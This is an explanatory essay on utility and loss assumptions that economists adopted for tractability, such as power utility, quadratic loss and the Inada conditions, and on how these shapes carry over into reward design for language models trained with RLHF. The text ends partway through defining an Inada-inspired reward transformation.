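# Utility assumptions borrowed from economics in AI objective design: value claims and mathematical conveniences

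## What a tractability assumption is, and what an AI objective is

A utility function gives a number to each outcome so that preferred outcomes get higher numbers. To use one in a model of saving, trade, growth or taxation, economists must specify how fast the number rises with income, how much a risk lowers it, and how much next year counts relative to this year. They often made these choices so that they could solve the model. A *tractability assumption* is an assumption that people make because they could not solve, estimate or compute the problem without it.

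People who build AI systems face a similar choice. They train a system to maximize a numerical score, called its *objective* or reward function, which also has a shape. Some of the shapes in use are familiar from economics, such as a fixed discount for each step of delay, a total that adds up separate goals, or a bonus that shrinks as a quantity grows. A convenient shape can distort the predictions or policy recommendations of an economic model, and in an AI objective it can distort what the system does. It therefore matters whether anyone can defend the shape as a *value claim*, a statement about what ought to be preferred, without appealing to ease of calculation. An assumption that someone made for convenience may still turn out to be harmless, or even right for reasons nobody had in mind at the time.

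### Objectives in AI training

For some tasks the objective is easy to write down. A chess program can get 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. Nobody knows how to write such a rule for scoring answers to an open-ended question. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a way of learning the score from people's judgements instead.

Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes RLHF in three steps. Developers first train a language model on examples of good answers, so that it answers questions instead of merely continuing the text. They then ask people to choose the better of two answers to the same prompt, and fit a second model to these choices. This *reward model* takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number. In the last step, the language model produces new answers, the reward model scores them, and a learning algorithm adjusts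 the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely. OpenAI's InstructGPT (2022) established this procedure as the standard pattern. RLHF is now only one part of the training that follows a model's initial training on text. For mathematics and other tasks with checkable answers, developers also use rewards that depend on whether the answer is correct.

The second step has to turn choices into numbers, and the usual bridge is the *logit choice formula*, also known as the Bradley-Terry model. If r_A and r_B are the scores of answers A and B, then

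P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)).

If two answers have equal scores, the formula gives each a 50 percent probability of being preferred. With a lead of one point, the higher-scoring answer's probability is 73 percent; with two points it is 88 percent, and with three it is 95 percent. Developers adjust the reward model to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. The penalty for each pair is minus the logarithm of the probability the formula gives the actual choice. It is about 0.13 if the preferred answer leads by two points and about 2.13 if it trails by two.

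Only the difference r_A − r_B appears in the formula. Scores of 5 and 4 fit the data as well as scores of −100 and −101, so the zero point is arbitrary. Because people compare answers to the same prompt, the zero point can also differ from one prompt to the next. This is harmless when the scores only rank answers within a prompt, but it can cause problems when scores are compared across prompts. In *Poolwise*, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026) used reward models to pick the best 30 percent of answers from a pool that covered many prompts. They trained matched reward models with and without a target for each prompt's average rating. At the larger of two model sizes, the version without the target was slightly better at ordering pairs within a prompt (76.1 against 75.3 percent correct), but the answers it selected had a mean helpfulness rating 0.118 points lower on a scale from 0 to 4.

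Descriptions of this procedure already use the language of economics. A statistical survey with the same title as Lambert's book, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), treats human feedback as partial observation of an underlying utility function. Lambert is more doubtful. In his account, a reward model at best compresses many dimensions of preference into one number, while people's preferences drift and depend on how the choices appear on a screen. He also warns about the word "value", which means an estimate of future reward in reinforcement learning and a moral principle in ethics. "Value claim", as defined above, uses the ethical sense.

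### Utility and its curvature

Marginal utility is the extra utility from one more small unit of something. Economists usually assume that it falls as the quantity grows, since a thousand dollars makes less difference to a rich person than to a poor one. A utility function with this property is called *concave*.

Concavity also describes an attitude to risk. Suppose a person ranks gambles by expected utility, the average of the possible outcomes' utilities weighted by their probabilities. If the utility function is concave, falling a certain distance below the average income lowers utility more than rising the same distance above it raises utility, so the person prefers a sure income to a gamble with the same average.

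The most common concave function in economics is *power utility*, or utility with constant relative risk aversion (CRRA). For a positive quantity of consumption c,

u(c) = (c^(1−η) − 1) / (1 − η) if η ≠ 1, and u(c) = ln c if η = 1.

The number η sets the curvature, and marginal utility is c^−η. Three values of η show how much depends on it.

| η | Utility u(c) | Marginal utility at c = 1, 2 and 10 | Sure income as good as an even chance of 10,000 or 40,000 |
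|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | c − 1 | 1, 1, 1 | 25,000 |
| 1 | ln c | 1, 0.5, 0.1 | 20,000 |
| 2 | 1 − 1/c | 1, 0.25, 0.01 | 16,000 |

At η = 0, only average consumption matters. At η = 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of utility, whatever the starting level. At η = 2, utility rises towards a ceiling of 1 as consumption grows and falls without limit as consumption nears zero. For every η above 0, the slope of the utility function goes to infinity as c nears zero and to zero as c grows. These two limits are the Inada conditions of growth theory.

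Constant relative risk aversion means that if both incomes in the gamble are ten times as large, the sure income is ten times as large too. This is convenient because an economist can ignore the size of the economy and describe risk aversion with a single number. The convenience doesn't show that people's attitudes to risk have this property, or that they should.

Utilities and reward-model scores are similar but not interchangeable. In expected utility theory, adding a constant to every utility or multiplying them all by the same positive number changes no choices. Reward scores also have no natural zero, but the logit formula gives them a unit, because doubling every score would turn a 73 percent preference into an 88 percent one. Power utility needs a real zero for c, which consumption has because consuming nothing is a definite state. A reward score of zero doesn't correspond to any such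 state, so anyone who wants to apply a power utility function to reward scores must first decide where zero lies.

### How economists and philosophers sort assumptions

In 1953 the economist Milton Friedman argued that economists can accept false assumptions about individual behaviour if their predictions about markets are roughly right. Philosophers answered by asking what the false assumptions were for. Béatrice Cherrier's *The Price of Virtue* (2023), a historical study of tractability in economics, starts its survey of their answers with Alan Musgrave, who in 1981 distinguished three uses of an assumption. The assumption that the government balances its budget can illustrate all three. As a *negligibility* assumption, it means that any actual deficit is too small to affect the phenomenon under study. As a *domain* assumption, it restricts the theory to governments that do balance their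 budgets. As a *heuristic* assumption, it simplifies an early stage of the argument, and the theorist intends to drop it later.

Anna Alexandrova, who studied how economists applied game theory to auctions, made a different distinction in 2006. Some assumptions define the situation, such as the number of bidders and the rules. Others are *derivation facilitators*, such as the assumption that a utility function is twice differentiable. The modeller makes these to complete the derivation and doesn't intend them to describe anybody.

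Frank Hindriks named tractability assumptions and treated them as a separate category. One of his cases is the work of the macroeconomist Robert Hall, who in the 1980s wanted to measure how far firms set prices above marginal cost. The data do not show this directly, and Hall could infer it only by assuming constant productivity growth, which he did despite contrary evidence. In *Unobservability, tractability and the battle of assumptions*, Hindriks (2005) distinguishes such assumptions from negligibility assumptions. Economists who call a factor negligible make a claim about the world that a measurement could refute, while those who appeal to tractability make a claim about the current state of their methods. Better methods can remove that justification, and Hindriks considers the relaxing of tractability assumptions an important source of progress in economics.

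Cherrier proposes three types of tractability. A model is theoretically tractable if one can manipulate and solve it, ideally with pencil and paper. It is empirically tractable if one can measure or estimate its quantities from data, which Hall found difficult. It is computationally tractable if the available machines can handle it. One assumption may make a model tractable in several of these ways. The Cobb-Douglas production function, which multiplies powers of capital and labour together, spread partly because economists could both solve models that contained it and estimate its parameters.

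The difference between these types matters for AI because economists have long valued the first. As late as 2008, Xavier Gabaix and David Laibson reserved "maximal tractability" for models that can be solved with pencil and paper. Reinforcement learning needs a score that a computer can calculate for each output, and enough data to fit that score if it is based on people's judgements, but it doesn't need a pencil-and-paper solution. A functional form that economists adopted to get a neat formula may therefore have lost its original justification before it was used in an AI objective.

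### Virtue, vice and trap

Economists have been frank about this, in passages that Cherrier collects. Joan Robinson wrote in 1932 that "a set of assumptions that is manageable is likely to be unreal". She chose the manageable set anyway, as a matter of temperament, and hoped for better techniques, but later turned against the approach. By 1993 Paul Krugman, whose trade models rest on famous simplifications, was calling the "silly assumptions" of such models "virtues, not vices", because they had opened years of productive research. Cherrier also searched economics articles in the JSTOR archive and found "tractable" and its relatives in about 40 articles from the 1930s and more than 1,500 from the 1980s. The literature grew enormously in those years, so the totals alone prove little. The change in how economists used the word is better evidence of a shift. Early writers often applied it to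 the world, as in "intractable" social problems, while later writers applied it almost entirely to models.

Economists also complained about these assumptions. James Tobin observed in 1986 that macroeconomists simplified even the individual's choices "in the interest of analytic tractability", using standard utility functions and equations that were linear by convention. Richard Lipsey objected in 2001 to models that assume labour markets clear "because it is tractable, not because it is right". Krugman himself conceded that economists make some silly assumptions "so often that they come to seem natural".

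Cherrier calls this last effect a *tractability trap*, in which a temporary convenience becomes a convention and then hinders change. Thomas Piketty and Emmanuel Saez gave an example with consequences for policy. A well-known model implies that the best tax on capital is zero. They considered this result unrealistic and attributed its persistence to the lack of a tractable alternative.

Economists offer a more modest defence of their own false assumptions. *Economic Models as Analogies* (Gilboa, Postlewaite and colleagues, 2013) suggests that economists often use a model as they would use a case from history. A model of a used-car market in which trade collapses is one such case, and the reader judges how closely a real market resembles it. This seems a fair description of much economic theory, and it makes a false assumption fairly safe, since a sensible reader will discount the parts that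 do not fit. An AI objective has no reader to make that judgement, and the training algorithm pushes the system towards whatever scores highest under the function as written, including in situations the designers never considered.

### Finding the assumptions that matter

Every model contains false assumptions, so we need a way to tell which ones are dangerous. Robert Solow's *A Contribution to the Theory of Economic Growth* (1956), the paper that founded modern growth theory, opens with a criterion. "All theory depends on assumptions which are not quite true," Solow wrote, and the art is to simplify in such a way that the results are not very sensitive to those assumptions. He called an assumption *crucial* if the results are sensitive to it. A crucial assumption needs to be reasonably realistic, and if it is dubious, so are the results.

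Solow criticised the growth model of Roy Harrod and Evsey Domar, in which production needs capital and labour in fixed proportions. Suppose that a country saves 12 percent of its output and needs four units of capital for each unit of output. Its capital can then grow at 12/4 = 3 percent a year. If the labour force grows at 4 percent, there are too few machines for the workers and unemployment rises. If it grows at 2 percent, machines stand idle. Capital and labour both stay fully employed only if the labour force grows at exactly 3 percent, so the economy is on a knife-edge. Solow kept the rest of the model but let firms substitute capital for labour. When capital grows faster than labour, firms use more of it per worker, each extra machine adds less output, and the growth of capital slows until it matches that of the labour force. With a Cobb-Douglas function, the knife-edge disappears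 because it resulted from the fixed proportions.

Solow's phrase "reasonably realistic" was open to broad interpretation. *The Artifact and the Experimental Report*, a historical chapter on his paper, argues that in practice the phrase had more to do with making the model work than with the facts of economic life. His criterion of sensitivity is more reliable.

Kuorikoski, Lehtinen and Marchionni (2010), in *Economic Modelling as Robustness Analysis*, propose a way to test whether a model's result depends on its tractability assumptions. They distinguish three kinds of assumption. *Substantial* assumptions describe the mechanism that interests the modeller, *Galilean* assumptions set aside disturbing influences, as a physicist sets aside friction, and tractability assumptions make the mathematics manageable. The modeller keeps the substantial assumptions, replaces the tractability assumptions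 with others, and derives the result again. The replacements may be just as false, as long as they are false in a different way. If the result still holds, it is less likely to be an artefact of the mathematics.

Kuorikoski and colleagues' main example is Krugman's 1991 model of why industry gathers in one region and leaves another as its periphery. In the model, firms cluster when economies of scale are large, market power is strong and transport is cheap. To derive this, Krugman assumed a utility function with a constant elasticity of substitution (the ease with which buyers switch between products never varies) and "iceberg" transport costs, under which a fraction of every shipment is lost in transit. In 2002 Gianmarco Ottaviano and colleagues derived the main result again with quadratic utility and linear transport costs. Kuorikoski and colleagues note that the new model lacks one feature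 of Krugman's, in which a temporary shock can permanently affect where industry settles.

One objection is that such a test compares models only with each other, so a result they all share may reflect something the models have in common that is absent from the world. Kuorikoski and colleagues accept that robustness cannot replace data, and claim only that it shows which parts of a model its results depend on. Lisciandra (2017), in *Robustness Analysis and Tractability in Modeling*, raises the more practical difficulty that modelers often cannot replace one tractability assumption without changing others. The iceberg cost saves Krugman from having to model a transport industry, but it also keeps the elasticity of demand constant, which other parts of the model need. If the iceberg cost is removed, those parts have to change as well, and the comparison no longer tests a single assumption. The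 2002 derivation seems to support her point, since it changed the utility function and the transport costs together.

The difficulty Lisciandra describes is less severe for AI objectives, at least in principle. An economist who replaces a tractability assumption still needs a model whose algebra can be worked out. An AI developer can change one term of a reward function, retrain the system and compare the behaviour. This can be expensive, and it shows only whether the assumption affects the behaviour. Deciding which version is better still requires a value judgement.

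### Quadratic loss

Quadratic loss is simple enough to work through in full. Suppose that a shopkeeper must order a stock a before knowing the demand X, and that the loss is the square of the error, (X − a)². Let μ be the mean of X and σ² its variance, a measure of spread. Write the error as (X − μ) + (μ − a), square it and take the average. The cross term vanishes, because X − μ averages zero, and what remains is

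expected loss = σ² + (μ − a)².

The order a appears only in the second term, which is smallest when a = μ. The best action is therefore to order the mean, and nothing else about the distribution affects it.

If demand is equally likely to be 90 or 110, the shopkeeper should order 100. If it is equally likely to be 0 or 200, the shopkeeper should still order 100. The expected loss is 100 in the first case and 10,000 in the second, so the spread certainly hurts, but it has no influence on the decision. (This holds when the spread is outside the decision maker's control. If some orders made demand more variable than others, σ² would depend on a and would count.)

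The same property holds for plans over many periods if the loss is quadratic and each period's state depends linearly on the last. Herbert Simon proved this in 1956 and named it *certainty equivalence*; the lecture notes *Certainty equivalence* credit Henri Theil with a similar result two years earlier. Hansen and Sargent, in *"Certainty Equivalence" and "Model Uncertainty"*, summarise the practical benefit as a two-step algorithm: find the best plan as though the future were known, then replace the unknown values with their best forecasts. This lets a planner separate forecasting from planning instead of weighing every possible future against every possible later response to it.

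This was a large saving on the computers of the 1950s, and it still mattered in 1979, when Robert Lucas and Thomas Sargent explained why most applied work used linear models. Quadratic objectives lead to linear decision rules, which economists could estimate from data. Under these rules, the best action is a weighted sum of what the decision maker observes. Lucas and Sargent wrote that there were "only compelling technical reasons given today's computer technology" for this choice. Other objectives would have raised no new problem of principle, just "a much higher computer bill". Central banks' models also came to use a quadratic loss function for missed targets. In 1997 Alan Blinder complained that academic economists used it "for reasons of mathematical convention, without thinking much about their substantive implications". Cherrier counts this among her traps.

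Assuming a quadratic loss has substantive implications for the shop, because it makes a surplus of ten units exactly as bad as a shortage of ten. Suppose instead that each unsold unit costs 1 and each missing unit costs 3. The best order is then 110 if demand is 90 or 110, and 200 if demand is 0 or 200. Mean demand is the same in both cases, but the best order changes with the spread. The lecture notes on *Certainty equivalence* include a case with two possible actions, where an unknown quantity is −1 with probability 1 − ε and (1/ε) − 1 with probability ε, so its mean is zero. Acting on the mean gives an expected loss of 3 − 4ε, while the best action gives a loss of 1. As the rare event becomes rarer and larger, the expected loss from acting on the mean approaches three times that of the best action.

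In a working paper on Simon and the economist John Muth, Klein describes how the same kind of model, in which a system moves from state to state, transformed control engineering in the 1960s and macroeconomics in the 1970s. Reinforcement learning grew out of optimal control, so some of the assumptions it shares with economics are a common inheritance and were not simply taken from economists. We therefore have to ask what each assumption was for.

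### Four questions for a borrowed assumption

The quadratic case suggests four questions to put to any assumption of this kind, and it gives a first set of answers.

1. *What did the assumption make solvable?* Quadratic loss made it possible to plan over many periods under uncertainty with very little computing power.
2. *Is there an independent argument for it as a value claim?* There is a partial one. Close to its lowest point almost any smooth loss curve looks like a parabola, so for small errors a quadratic is a fair stand-in for whatever people really care about. The argument gives out when errors are large, or when a shortage is plainly worse than a surplus.
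3. *Does the conclusion survive its replacement?* The advice to order the mean does not survive a lopsided loss, and so the assumption is crucial in Solow's sense.
4. *Does the original reason still hold where the assumption is now used?* An ordinary computer can solve the shopkeeper's problem for any loss curve in an instant. A controller that has to recompute its action a thousand times a second may still need the shortcut.

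## The Inada conditions in growth theory

The Inada conditions fix the slope of a function at its two ends. Economists first wrote them down for production and only later applied them to utility. Let f(k) be output per worker when each worker has k units of capital, and let f′(k) be its slope, the marginal product of capital. The function is increasing and concave, f(0) = 0, and

f′(k) → ∞ as k → 0, and f′(k) → 0 as k → ∞.

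For f(k) = k^0.3, the marginal product is 0.3k^−0.7, which is about 38 at k = 0.001, 0.3 at k = 1 and 0.002 at k = 1,000. When economists write output as a function F(K, L) of total capital K and labour L, they require the marginal product of each input to approach infinity as that input approaches zero, and to approach zero as that input grows without bound, which makes four conditions.

The Inada condition at zero applies to the slope of the utility function and doesn't restrict its value. Both ln c and √c become infinitely steep as c approaches zero, but ln c falls to minus infinity while √c falls only to 0. The condition therefore means that the first tiny amount of consumption is worth more per unit than any later amount, but not that having nothing is infinitely bad. This difference matters when choices involve risk.

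### From production to utility

The conditions come from models of an economy with two sectors, one making consumption goods and the other capital goods. In *On a Two-Sector Model of Economic Growth* (1961; 1971 reprint), Hirofumi Uzawa proved that balanced growth is globally stable under "neoclassical hypotheses", meaning that wherever such an economy starts, it approaches a path on which capital and labour grow at the same rate. Uzawa's *Optimal Growth in a Two-Sector Model of Capital Accumulation*, a Stanford technical report of May 1963, states the conditions' limits explicitly, just after the remark that both factors are "indispensable". In the same year the *Review of Economic Studies* printed another two-sector paper by Uzawa, followed directly by a comment and generalisation by Ken-Ichi Inada.

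The conditions are named after Inada, but Uzawa seems to have used them first. *Almost sure convergence to zero in stochastic growth models* (Kamihigashi, 2003) notes that Inada followed Uzawa in using them, and that neither gave an economic justification. *A Note on the Characterization of the Neoclassical Production Function* (Irmen and Maußner, 2017) points out that Inada just called them "derivative conditions". Inada's *On the Stability of Growth Equilibria in Two-Sector Models* (1971 reprint) opens by praising Uzawa's "ingenious" paper.

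Greiner's encyclopedia entry *Inada Conditions* uses Solow's one-sector model to show what the limits do. Saving per worker is a fraction s of output per worker, f(k), where k is capital per worker. Keeping k constant requires investment of (n + δ)k per worker, where n is the growth rate of the labour force and δ is the rate at which capital wears out. Saving per unit of capital, s·f(k)/k, grows without bound as k approaches zero because of the limit at zero, and falls towards zero as k increases because of the limit at infinity. It therefore equals n + δ, the investment required per unit of capital, at exactly one value of k. With f(k) = k^0.3, s = 0.2 and n + δ = 0.1, that value is 2.69. Capital per worker rises when it is below this value and falls when it is above it.

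Economists at the time regarded imposing the Inada conditions as routine technical work. In a 1965 passage reproduced in HET Website's *The Uzawa Two-Sector*, Frank Hahn called all the assumptions behind a unique momentary equilibrium "terrible". He thought the rest of the theory was about ensuring a steady state with positive prices for capital and labour.

The extension of the conditions to utility functions is harder to date. Uzawa's planner in the 1963 report maximises a discounted sum of consumption per head, so marginal utility is constant. *The Neoclassical Growth Model and Twentieth-Century Economics* (Boianovsky and Hoover, 2009) recounts how David Cass and others combined Solow's production side with Frank Ramsey's much older model of saving during the 1960s. In this line of work the planner's utility function could be curved. Tjalling Koopmans, who also worked on optimal growth,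 acknowledged in *Study week on the econometric approach to development planning* that he made total utility an integral over time "for reasons of mathematical simplicity, and at some cost in 'realism'". By the early 1980s infinite marginal utility at zero was a standard assumption in one branch of the field, and *A Nonsmooth, Nonconvex Model of Optimal Growth* (Kamihigashi and Roy, 2003) lists several models that use it. Economists were now using limits that had described the productivity of capital and labour to describe people's preferences, and one recent proposal applies them to the rewards of language models.

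### Why concavity is not enough

An *interior solution* is an optimum with some of everything, and a *corner solution* is an optimum with none of at least one thing. Diminishing marginal utility does not by itself guarantee an interior solution, even though each further unit of one thing makes the alternatives more attractive by comparison.

Suppose someone divides one unit of a resource into a and b to maximise 3 ln(1 + a) + ln(1 + b), where both terms are concave. The marginal utility of a, 3/(1 + a), falls from 3 to 1.5 as a rises from 0 to 1, while the marginal utility of b, 1/(1 + b), never exceeds 1. The best division is therefore a = 1 and b = 0. If the person maximises 3 ln a + ln b instead, the marginal utility of b is 1/b, which grows without bound as b approaches 0, so some of the resource must go to b. Setting 3/a equal to 1/b gives a = 0.75 and b = 0.25.

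The corner in the first problem results from scarcity. With ten units to divide, the same function gives a = 8 and b = 2. The second result doesn't require an infinite slope. With 3 ln(0.001 + a) + ln(0.001 + b), the marginal utility of b at zero is 1,000, and the best b is 0.2495, practically the same as before. By assuming an infinite slope, the theorist avoids having to work out how steep the slope must be.

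An interior solution can also be very unequal. If the weight on a is 1,000 instead of 3, the logarithmic function assigns b one part in 1,001. That share is positive, as the theorem requires, but negligible for most purposes.

### The proof for saving and consumption

*Interior Optima and the Inada Conditions* (Aliprantis, Camera and Ruscitti, 2007) proves the corresponding result for an economy that lasts forever. Each year begins with a stock of capital x, which produces f(x) and is then used up. A planner consumes part of the output, c, and saves the rest as next year's capital. The planner maximises the sum of u(c) over all years, with each year's utility counting γ times as much as the previous year's. If f and u both satisfy the Inada conditions and u is bounded, the planner always saves something and always consumes something.

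Suppose that the planner saves nothing. There is then no capital next year, and consumption is zero forever after. Compare this with saving a small amount y and consuming everything it produces next year. The net gain from a slightly larger y is

γ·u′(f(y))·f′(y) − u′(f(x) − y).

As y shrinks towards zero, the first term grows without limit, while the second stays close to u′(f(x)), which is finite. Saving a little is therefore better than saving nothing. If f and u are both square roots, γ = 0.9 and x = 1, saving 1 percent of output lowers utility today by 0.005 and adds 0.285 in discounted utility from next year.

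If the planner saves everything, moving a small amount from saving to consumption lowers the value of the capital stock by a finite amount per unit, because that value is a concave function of the stock's size and has a finite slope at any positive stock. The utility gained per unit is u′ near zero, which has no upper limit, so consuming a little is better than consuming nothing. Earlier proofs started from an optimal plan and showed that it was interior, whereas Aliprantis and colleagues do not start from an optimal plan.

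In the first half, an infinite slope in either f or u would be enough, since the two slopes multiply each other, but the second half depends on u alone. This explains how Uzawa's 1963 report, one of the first papers to state the Inada conditions, can recommend a corner solution. Production in the report satisfies the conditions, but utility is a straight line. When consumption goods need more capital per worker than capital goods do, and there is no minimum consumption, Uzawa finds that a country with little capital should produce only capital goods and consume nothing until capital per worker reaches a critical level.

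Aliprantis and colleagues say the conditions are so common because they guarantee this interior property along the equilibrium path. This is useful because each choice then satisfies an equation. In Uzawa's report, by contrast, six of the eight optimality conditions are inequalities, each of which becomes an equality only when some quantity is positive or some constraint is slack. To solve the model, Uzawa has to work out which of them hold as equalities in each phase of growth. An interior solution removes that work, but it is not the only way to get the equations. Kamihigashi (2006), in *Stochastic Optimal Growth with Bounded or Unbounded Utility*, derives the usual condition linking consumption in successive years without requiring the production function to meet either limit.

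### The condition at infinity decides whether growth lasts

The limit at infinity does more than simplify the algebra, so it is not a harmless convenience. In *A Convex Model of Equilibrium Growth*, Jones and Manuelli (1990) complained that standard models led to the "startling conclusion" that income per head stops growing unless technology improves for reasons outside the model. They traced this to the marginal product of capital.

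People postpone consumption when the return on capital more than makes up for their impatience. The return depends on the marginal product, so if the marginal product falls towards zero, accumulation must end at some stock of capital where the return only just compensates for waiting. But concavity requires only that the marginal product keep falling, and it can fall towards a positive number. Jones and Manuelli therefore considered functions of the form f(k) = bk + g(k), in which the slope never drops below b.

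One example has the production function f(k) = Ak + k^0.3, power utility with η = 2, a discount factor γ = 0.96 and depreciation δ = 0.05. On an optimal path, consumption grows from one year to the next by the factor [γ(f′(k) + 1 − δ)]^(1/η), where k is capital per worker in the later year.

| k | Marginal product, A = 0 | Consumption growth, A = 0 | Marginal product, A = 0.15 | Consumption growth, A = 0.15 |
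|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.300 | 9.5% | 0.450 | 15.9% |
| 10 | 0.060 | −1.5% | 0.210 | 5.5% |
| 100 | 0.012 | −3.9% | 0.162 | 3.3% |
| 1,000 | 0.002 | −4.4% | 0.152 | 2.9% |

With A = 0, the economy settles at k = 5.44, even if it starts with more capital. With A = 0.15, growth slows as capital accumulates but always stays above 2.76 percent a year. Both production functions are increasing, concave and infinitely steep at zero, and at k = 0.1 their outputs differ by only 3 percent, so they would be hard to tell apart by observing a poor economy.

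The condition at infinity also affects policy conclusions. If a tax takes a fifth of the marginal product of capital and A = 0.15, long-run growth falls permanently from about 2.8 to about 1.4 percent a year. If A = 0, long-run growth is zero with or without the tax, and the tax only lowers the level at which the economy settles. The condition is therefore a crucial assumption in Solow's sense, and Jones and Manuelli note that Solow considered technologies like theirs in 1956. Boianovsky and Hoover report that the revival of growth theory in the 1980s began by replacing diminishing returns to capital with constant returns to capital in a broad sense.

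In practice, growth depends on the size of the marginal product over the range of capital an economy can reach, and the limit at infinity is a poor summary of that. Dropping the condition does not ensure growth, because A must exceed 0.0917 with these numbers. At A = 0.05 the economy still comes to rest, at k = 16.8. Growth can also last a long time when the condition holds. Replacing the term 0.15k with 0.15k^0.99 makes the marginal product fall to zero, as the condition requires, but so slowly that growth ends only when k is near 10^21. Reaching that level from k = 1 takes more than a thousand years.

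### What the conditions say about substitution

The conditions also restrict how easily firms can replace labour with capital, which the elasticity of substitution measures. Among production functions with a constant elasticity, only Cobb-Douglas, whose elasticity is 1, satisfies all the conditions. Irmen and Maußner give formulas for the limits of the marginal product of capital. If capital has a weight of 0.3, the scale factor is 1 and the elasticity is 2, the marginal product never falls below 0.09, so the condition at infinity fails. If the elasticity is instead 0.5, the marginal product never rises above 3.33, so the condition at zero fails.

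In 2003 Paulo Barelli and Samuel de Abreu Pessoa argued that any production function satisfying the Inada conditions must behave like a Cobb-Douglas function at the extremes. Anastasia Litina and Theodore Palivos corrected them in 2008, showing that a function whose elasticity of substitution approaches 1 need not approach Cobb-Douglas. For example, if a function behaves like k/ln k for large k, its slope falls to zero and its elasticity of substitution tends to 1, but capital's share of output rises towards 100 percent. Under Cobb-Douglas, that share would be a constant below 100 percent. The corrected result, that the elasticity must approach 1, is still a substantial restriction. Anyone who adopts the conditions to simplify the algebra also partly assumes an answer to the empirical question of how well machines replace workers in a very capital-rich economy.

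Irmen and Maußner offer a way to see what one is agreeing to. For a production function with constant returns to scale and positive, diminishing marginal products, they prove that the four Inada conditions are equivalent to four plainer statements:

- without capital there is no output, and without labour there is none;
- with a fixed amount of capital, enough labour can produce any quantity of output, and the same holds with the roles reversed.

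Part of the proof assumes that labour is essential, so output goes to zero as workers are removed and the number of machines stays fixed. Output per machine then goes to zero as well. With constant returns, output per machine depends only on the ratio of machines to workers, so it must also go to zero when the number of workers stays fixed and the number of machines grows without limit. The marginal product of capital is below this average product, so it goes to zero too.

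Irmen and Maußner mean this as a defence, and it is a good defence of the first statement, because production without capital or without labour was hard to imagine in 1963. The second statement is much harder to defend. Under the function K^0.3·L^0.7, one machine produces 126 times as much with a thousand workers as with one, and 15,849 times as much with a million. In *Inada Conditions and the Law of Diminishing Returns*, Färe and Primont (2002) prove that the conditions contradict Ronald Shephard's version of the law of diminishing returns, and conclude that economists must choose between the two.

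With more than two inputs, the equivalence holds in only one direction. Irmen and Maußner construct a function of three inputs that satisfies all six Inada conditions but still gives positive output without the third. Similarly, the utility function √a + √b is infinitely steep at b = 0, but someone with plenty of a and no b still has high utility, so an infinite slope at zero does not make an input or a good necessary.

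### Large shocks and the condition at zero

The condition at zero also has a hidden effect. In 1972 William Brock and Leonard Mirman studied economic growth with random shocks to production, such as good and bad harvests. They proved that on the optimal path, capital settles into a stable pattern of fluctuations around a positive level. Most later versions of the theorem assume infinite marginal product at zero, and Kamihigashi examines what happens without that assumption.

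Let m be the highest output that a unit of capital can produce in a year with an average shock. If production is concave and the Inada condition at zero fails, m is finite. Next year's capital can never exceed the shock times m times this year's capital, even if people save everything. Suppose m = 2 and the shock is either 1.9 or 0.1 with equal probability, so that it averages 1. At best, a good year multiplies capital by 3.8 and a bad year by 0.2, so one of each leaves 0.76 of the original stock. Over many years good and bad come about equally often, so capital shrinks towards zero with probability 1 whatever the saving rate or objective, even though expected output is up to twice the capital that goes in.

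In general, capital dies out if ln m plus the average logarithm of the shock is negative. If the shocks are log-normal, this happens when the variance of their logarithm exceeds 2 ln m.

The Inada condition at zero excludes this outcome by assumption. With f(k) = √k, a capital stock of 0.0001 produces 0.01, a hundred times as much. The less capital a disaster leaves, the more each remaining unit produces. Kamihigashi found no justification for the condition except "mathematical convenience", and an earlier discussion paper of the same title calls it "difficult to justify on economic grounds". Cherrier's term "tractability trap" seems apt here, since an assumption adopted for its smooth behaviour obscured the possibility of economic collapse for thirty years.

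A model can derive survival instead of assuming it. *Stochastic Growth, Conservation of Capital and Convergence to a Positive Steady State* (Mitra and Roy, 2022) studies economies in which the productivity of capital is bounded and shocks may be large. It gives a condition, which depends on the planner's risk aversion, under which the planner's optimal policy is to save enough to avoid extinction.

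### Corners in practice, and the case for essential needs

No shopper owns a little of everything on sale, but every shopper would if every good had infinite marginal utility at zero and buying a little of it were always possible. Trade between countries is a more careful test, because the standard demand functions in trade theory have this infinite slope. Elhanan Helpman, Marc Melitz and Yona Rubinstein reported in 2008 that about half of the country pairs in their sample of 158 countries did not trade with each other.

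This finding does not by itself refute the utility function. Helpman and colleagues kept a standard demand function and explained the zeros with the fixed cost of entering a foreign market, which in some countries no firm was productive enough to recover. Buyers might be willing to pay a huge price for the first gram, but selling a gram earns too little to cover the cost of entry. Kamihigashi and Roy similarly note that fixed costs and indivisible equipment are common in production, and that economists assume smoothness "purely for analytical convenience". The evidence does show that an infinite slope does not guarantee an interior outcome when even small quantities carry fixed costs, so a model that leaves out those costs will miss many of the zeros.

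As a value claim, the condition is easiest to defend for things nobody can do without. Food and water have no substitutes when a person has almost none, and it seems right that a small amount should then outrank any luxury. This supports a very steep utility function for a short list of goods, but not for every product in a shop. Even for food, the condition puts the steepness at zero consumption, when it should be around the amount a person needs to stay alive. A person with half that amount starves, although consumption is positive and the theorem is satisfied.

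Uzawa's report handles this better than the conditions that came out of it. Uzawa required consumption per worker to be at least a fixed minimum. The optimal plan keeps consumption at that minimum and invests the rest until capital reaches a critical level, and only then lets consumption rise. An explicit minimum also shows when the need cannot be met. In a country with little capital and a fast-growing population, feeding everyone may leave too little to invest, a case Uzawa connected with what development economists called "the vicious circle of poverty". An infinite slope at zero would not expose this problem, because a plan that gives every person a tiny amount is already an interior solution.

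## An Inada-inspired reward for language models

Developers usually want a language model to have several qualities, such as helpfulness and harmlessness. A common method is to train a reward model for each quality and add up the scores. In *Utility-inspired Reward Transformations Improve Reinforcement Learning Training of Language Models*, Maura-Rivero, Nagpal and colleagues (2025) argue that this sum mishandles both very low and very high scores. They propose transforming the scores with a curve from economics before adding them.

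When a reward is the sum of scores for several qualities, good scores on some can hide a terrible score on another. The sum also rewards one more point on an already satisfactory quality as much as one more point on a quality that is unacceptably low. A workshop version of the paper by Maura-Rivero, Nagpal and colleagues (2026), under the same title, illustrates the first problem with a user in a county jail who asks about common methods of escape. One answer recommends destroying the building along with the people in it. Another mentions a broken window and warns that this could cause harm. If the first answer scores higher on helpfulness by as much as it scores lower on harmlessness, both answers get the same total.

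### The transformation

The *Inada Reward Transformation* replaces a score r with

T(r) = u(r − τ + 1) if r > τ, and T(r) = β(r − τ) if r ≤ τ,

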